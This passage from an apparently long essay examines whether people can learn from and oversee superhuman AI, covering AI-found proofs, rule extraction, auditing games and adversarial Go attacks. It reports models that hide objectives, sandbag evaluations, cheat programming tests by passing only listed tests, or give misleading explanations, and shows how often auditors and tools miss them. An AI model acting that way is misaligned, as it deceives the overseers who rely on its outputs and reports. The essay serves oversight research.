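Maier outlines the argument, which works by contradiction. It uses networks of small components that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate part of the proof shows that such networks cannot be smaller than a certain limit. If some algorithm multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4, it could be used to compress these networks repeatedly until they were smaller than the limit allows, so no such algorithm exists. Most of the 111 pages describe the compression step.

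That summary is about as much as an outsider can take in, and in the first days specialists did not have much more. But there was soon excellent reason to believe the theorem, because OpenAI had formalised the exponent in Lean and the formal proof passed an outside check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its 592 modules and ran it through two separately written checkers, which both accepted it. A person who relies on this has to trust the checkers and read the statement of the theorem, which Maier describes as short and clear, but does not need to follow the proof.

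Reading the formal statement carefully matters, because an overseer who saw only the words "verified in Lean" would not know that it differs from the written theorem. The formal version covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the written theorem also allows division and gives an explicit minimum number of multiplications for each size of matrix. The difference is small, since Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

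The checkers also did not identify what was most interesting in the proof. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT read the paper after its release and noticed that the limit on list-testing networks was itself a major result. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) recounts this from a report in *New Scientist*. Earlier lower bounds on the size of Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the input. The new bound grows faster, by a power of the logarithm of that length. Researchers had wanted such a bound since the 1970s, but OpenAI had not mentioned it.

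Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers did not yet understand how the model had arrived at the bound, but he was confident that it was correct. The proof was public and complete, and parts of it had been through a checker, but the people who published it had not recognized the result it contained. Roycroft's phrase for the endgame database, "inert but absolute", also fits this proof. Someone still had to read it to find the hidden result, but two attentive readers did so within days, so a proof is much easier to learn from than a table of positions.

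The contrast with the October proof is due partly to time and partly to difficulty. Specialists had four weeks to produce their first explanations of the faster method, while the lower bound had been public for only eleven days when Faisal wrote. The faster method also relies on a trick that fits in a few lines, and the lower bound may have no equivalent. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the new solutions, although he now assumes that proofs released by the leading AI companies are correct unless he hears otherwise.

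In medicine, students and ophthalmologists fully understood what they were taught, but it accounted for only part of what the networks could do, and people could verify the rest only by counting right answers. In mathematics, by contrast, people can verify everything and then choose how much of it to understand. They can do this because a theorem can be stated exactly and its proof written out in full, but no comparable proof exists for a network's judgement that a lesion is malignant.

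### Which cases get published

All of these reports are biased towards successes, and it is often impossible to tell by how much. When OpenAI announced its ten proofs in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. That number has no bearing on whether the proofs are correct, but it is important for estimating how often people can learn something from a model.

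Attempts to learn from AI proofs in bulk are also selective. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for reusable ideas in 38 of these families, chosen for the prominence of their problems. Xie repeatedly found established theorems applied in settings where nobody seemed to have used them. For example, a 1983 result about certain maps helped settle a question about an infinite group. Mathematicians should find such ideas relatively easy to absorb because they already know the vocabulary. Xie found no new foundational theory.

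Xie reports one completed case of reuse. A lemma from a proof about circuits with three layers of gates, combined with classical techniques, gave a new theorem that extends to circuits of every fixed depth from three upwards. The 38 families probably contain more reusable ideas than this one success suggests, because the survey appeared in the same month as the release. But an AI system did the initial reading of each family, so the survey is better evidence that ideas can be extracted from these proofs than that people have learned them.

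Failures become known when other people can check the work. Maier recounts that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October after a sign error was found. None had been formalised. In medicine, there is no such public record when students fail to learn a lesson, and the researchers may not write it up.

Delavari and colleagues are unusual in reporting the whole count, from 14 hypotheses to nine and then five, but even they chose a task on which networks were already known to succeed. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026), reviewed methods that search retinal images for abnormalities without specifying in advance what to look for. These methods can find signs of disease that ophthalmologists already know, and they work best when the signs have strong contrast and clear edges,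 but the review describes the discovery of new signs as a hope for the future.

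## Tests of whether such knowledge helps people oversee a model

Nobody tested whether the ophthalmologists, grandmasters and Go professionals could supervise the systems they had learned from. Whether their knowledge would have made them good overseers depends on the task, because predicting a system, judging its outputs and finding its hidden faults each require a different kind of knowledge.

### What each job needs

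Someone who plans around a system, such as a nurse who needs to know which patients it will flag, mostly has to predict its output in ordinary cases. Overall fidelity is the right measure for this, and a short rule set can score well on it.

Someone who judges a model's outputs has to know the right answer, or at least recognise a wrong one. In terms of Zhou's dilemma, this overseer needs rule extraction using the network, because an overseer who follows rules that perfectly copy the system will approve all its mistakes. Occasionally a program can judge the outputs instead, as Lean does for proofs.

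Finding wrong aims or hidden faults depends on rare cases, where a summary is least reliable. Suppose a bank's model handles 10,000 loan applications and approves 20 of them only because they name a particular broker. Rules that omit the broker but otherwise match the model have a fidelity of 99.8%. An auditor who compares the rules with the model on 100 random applications has an 18% chance of finding a disagreement, and would need about 1,400 applications for a 95% chance. Extraction methods that drop rules covering few cases would drop the broker rule early.

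### Three proposals for using what a model knows

One proposal avoids most of these jobs by never deploying the model. Evan Hubinger describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his interpretation of the views of Olah, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. People would train a network to predict data, study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, an approach Olah called "microscope AI". A microscope version of Google Translate would give users its knowledge of languages instead of translations. Since the network takes no actions, people only have to check that what they extract is true. Delavari and colleagues did this kind of check on a small scale when they tested their ideas about retinas on new photographs.

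People who use only the extracted knowledge give up whatever extraction loses. The retina formula failed to capture over a third of the networks' advantage, and a hospital that cared about that third would want to use the network. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act, and put more hope in using the same tools for auditing. Olah also expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because their concepts would get crisper, and then harder again as the concepts became alien. If so, the microscope would work worst on superhuman systems. He thought people could translate a network into code they could understand, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Code that long is far outside Michie's human window for any one overseer.

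A second proposal has people make the judgements with the help of knowledge that a machine has put into words. Beth Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a simplified account of an idea by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An algorithm searches for the instructions z with the highest score:

$$\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x, z)$$

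The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The sum measures how much probability people following the instructions would give to the correct answer y for each known example x. Models that imitate people's judgements do most of the scoring because people don't have time to rate every candidate. People then apply the highest-scoring instructions to new cases, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

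Barnes gives the example of a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit these photographs equally well, but only the first also fits a husky on grass. The first description is chosen because people find it far more plausible.

Enough data can outweigh people's judgement of what is plausible. Suppose people find the description of the dog a hundred times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, but the description gives each husky photograph a 90% chance of being a husky, while the rule gives 95%. The rule then has the higher score once there are 86 husky photographs. A method meant to teach people surprising truths has to allow this, but as a result their common sense protects them only against errors that the data do not strongly favour.

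Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A text that contained everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and it is unclear how instructions about protein folding could help a person. One alternative is to let z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, so that people can leave some of the work to it. Barnes sees the key challenge for both this and microscope AI as whether there is any version of a network's knowledge that people can understand, a question Michie also asked about chess endings.

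In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model teach a person through a long conversation, tracking what the learner knows and choosing its explanations accordingly. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduces a new word for a concept the player lacks, and sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability. This approach would add the verbal explanations that were missing from the grandmaster study.

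Kim and colleagues concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could steer the conversation away from important behaviour, so they think inspecting a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its internals, and looking for contradictions between its explanations and the effects of the changes. Their position paper reports no experiment on either idea. Controlled tests would be difficult because each learner's replies change the lesson.

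### Accounts that suit the reader

All three proposals favour descriptions that people find clear or plausible, but such descriptions may not match the model. In Barnes's annotated network, for example, the note "husky detector" on a part that detects snow would fit the training photographs.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that rules describing a model can badly mislead people about whether to trust it. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates, and wrote three sets of rules describing it. Of the students, 41 then saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they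 would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The misleading rules could match the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. If two features have had the same value in every case so far, a model can use one and its explanation the other, and their predictions will agree until the features differ.

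Unlike most developers of extraction methods, the researchers intended to mislead. But a method that favors familiar concepts, such as Trepan Reloaded, pushes its rules in a similar direction without anyone intending it.

One reply is that an untrue account of the model does little harm when people act on the account and leave the model switched off. The five differences between male and female eyes are useful whether or not the network relies on them. This is a good defence of microscope AI. A weaker version applies to imitative generalisation, where instructions have to help people label known examples correctly, but that test covers only the kinds of cases in the data. Neither defence applies to the law students, who were deciding whether to deploy the model itself.

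Another response is to let the reader ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining students a tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense, because asking about race counters the trick that made the rules misleading.

### Can tools expose an untrue account?

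Interpretability tools might do the same for language models by showing what drives an answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting known rules in 720 small models. Each model received ten facts and answered yes or no by following a decision tree that used one to four of them. Some models explained their answers truthfully, some had no training in explaining them, and some confidently cited facts that hadn't affected the answer.

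One language model received ten of a small model's answers, and in some conditions a tool's output, then wrote a rule. A second language model applied the rule to 90 new cases. This is rule extraction with a language model as the extractor, and the score is the rule's fidelity.

When the small models were truthful, asking them for reasons worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, the best tools, which measure how strongly each fact affects the answer, raised fidelity by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Models that explain themselves may therefore be the best source of explanations while they are honest, but the tools offer only modest help when they are not. Zhong and colleagues point out that rules this simple are a favourable case for the tools.

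Behaviour that nobody planted is harder still. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small program's random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. With the names changed to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

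The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour. But overseers most need to know that the feature caused the behaviour, and one tool's output included this in only 0.6% of the cases where it was true.

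The predictors in both studies were AI models, so people might do better or worse with the same tools. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations they are meant to test.

### Knowing when to rely on a model

A person can also learn where a model is reliable without learning what it knows. Mozannar and colleagues have proposed two ways to teach this. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) uses selected examples, and *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) uses rules in ordinary language, which people study before they start working with the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a person who knew exactly where the model was reliable would score higher than either the model or the person alone.

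People without such training usually fall short of that. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The table gives the average differences, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
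| The same, where the person is better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI is better than the person | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgement.

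That is discouraging for the overseer of a superhuman system, who is by definition in the bottom row of the table. Explanations made no significant difference on average, but the experiments varied so widely that some kinds of explanation may well help. The averages also don't show whether human oversight is worthwhile. Losing four points on hotel reviews would be acceptable if the person also stopped a rare disaster, but a study of average performance would hardly reflect that benefit.

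### Searching for a planted aim

Researchers can't easily test whether people notice wrong aims in real models, because nobody knows which models have them. So they plant a wrong aim in a model and see whether others can find it, which they call an auditing game. In an early version that Hubinger describes, one researcher alters an image network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher has to work out the change using only interpretability tools.

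Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a more elaborate target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An overseer could learn to predict each habit and still miss the motivation, which matters more because it could produce habits nobody has seen yet.

People have had mixed results when auditing models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and three teams identified the aim. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of three or four people five models, some of which hid their abilities in tests. The team classified one model correctly after 160 person-hours and two after another 80, both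 fewer than guessing would get right on average.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave the investigator different tools. The investigator had ten guesses per attempt, and another model judged whether any was right.

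With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied prompts and showing the investigator the results. Tools that read a model's internals helped with some targets and hurt with others, and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. They did help in one case, where a model was subtly biased against AI regulation, raising the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts, but several other tools reached 14 or 15.

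The investigator often had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Evidently, a readable description of part of a model is not enough for a reader who doesn't already suspect the right problem.

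Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that had all helped in earlier auditing games, and found that they made no difference with behaviour that nobody had planted.

### A fault that an amateur could exploit

The most successful use of machine-found knowledge against a superhuman system comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the engine that researchers used to grade professional games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than any person, yet it plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

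The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't collapse until one move before the capture. An overseer who trusted that estimate would have no warning.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick*. Without computer help during play, Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Mezha.Media reports that Pelrine told the Financial Times the method was "not completely trivial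 but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

By contrast, professionals had spent years studying what the engines do well, but they still could not match the engines and had not found the fault. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before. Learning this one fault improved Pelrine's results more than learning the engines' openings improved those of much stronger players.

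In the apartment-pricing experiments, a warning about unusual apartments undid the harm from seeing the model's weights, which suggests something similar about oversight. Faults may be easier to teach than skill because a fault can be a single pattern, whereas skill is spread over thousands of positions. This fits the better results from teaching one tip or one short strategy.

But Pelrine was trying to beat KataGo, which is easier than supervising it. He could steer the game towards positions that KataGo handled badly, while an overseer has to recognise dangerous cases as they come up. Knowing about KataGo's weakness with rings of stones also gives no protection against its other faults. The attacking program found this weakness by playing over a million games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, and each game had a clear winner. Many decisions at a bank or hospital have no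 such clear result. None of these experiments ran the most useful test, which would teach one group a system's skill and another its faults, then compare how many bad outputs each group caught.

Until someone runs this test, overseers should probably spend their first hours on known faults. They will still need to know the subject to recognise new faults, as the radiologist did when noticing that a program's explanation had left out a patch in the lung.

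### Months of study and models that change

Knowledge of a fault can go out of date quickly. In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began including positions from the attack in a tiny share of its training games. The original attacking program then won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version of KataGo, which was run at a low search setting. Five months is a short time for people to learn a system. Going by the trend Choi and colleagues measured, Go professionals closed only about 14% of the gap to the engine in the opening during their first two full quarters with superhuman engines.

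This type of weakness lasted much longer than the particular attack. After more training, the attacking program won 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo at a superhuman setting. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack won 65% of games against KataGo's defences of December 2023, and 56% against those of May 2024 with KataGo searching far more deeply.

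Other Go programs have the same weakness, and people seem to have adapted the attack to them better than the program they learned it from. That program, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another engine, ELF OpenGo. People who had learned the attack beat both engines and at least two others, though Wang and colleagues don't report how often they lost. An overseer who understands why an attack works may therefore be able to apply some of that knowledge to the next model.

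A detailed description of one network is likely to go out of date soonest. Trees extracted from ten training runs of the same hospital network often disagreed, although the task had not changed. Facts about the world stay useful much longer. Sun-damaged skin will still be evidence of actinic keratosis after a hospital replaces its network, and Roycroft's phases still describe how two bishops beat a knight. Months of study are easiest to justify for such facts, which help people judge a model's outputs but do little to help them find a new model's faults.

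Language models change quickly enough for this to matter. In a single study, Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8 to make predictions and Claude Fable 5 to tune the tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that unassisted people may be unable to audit all the models that need it. Taylor and colleagues' team spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model and still got most of them wrong. An AI agent's investigation of one odd behaviour cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars. Machines will probably do most of the searching, leaving people to judge one model's reports about another.
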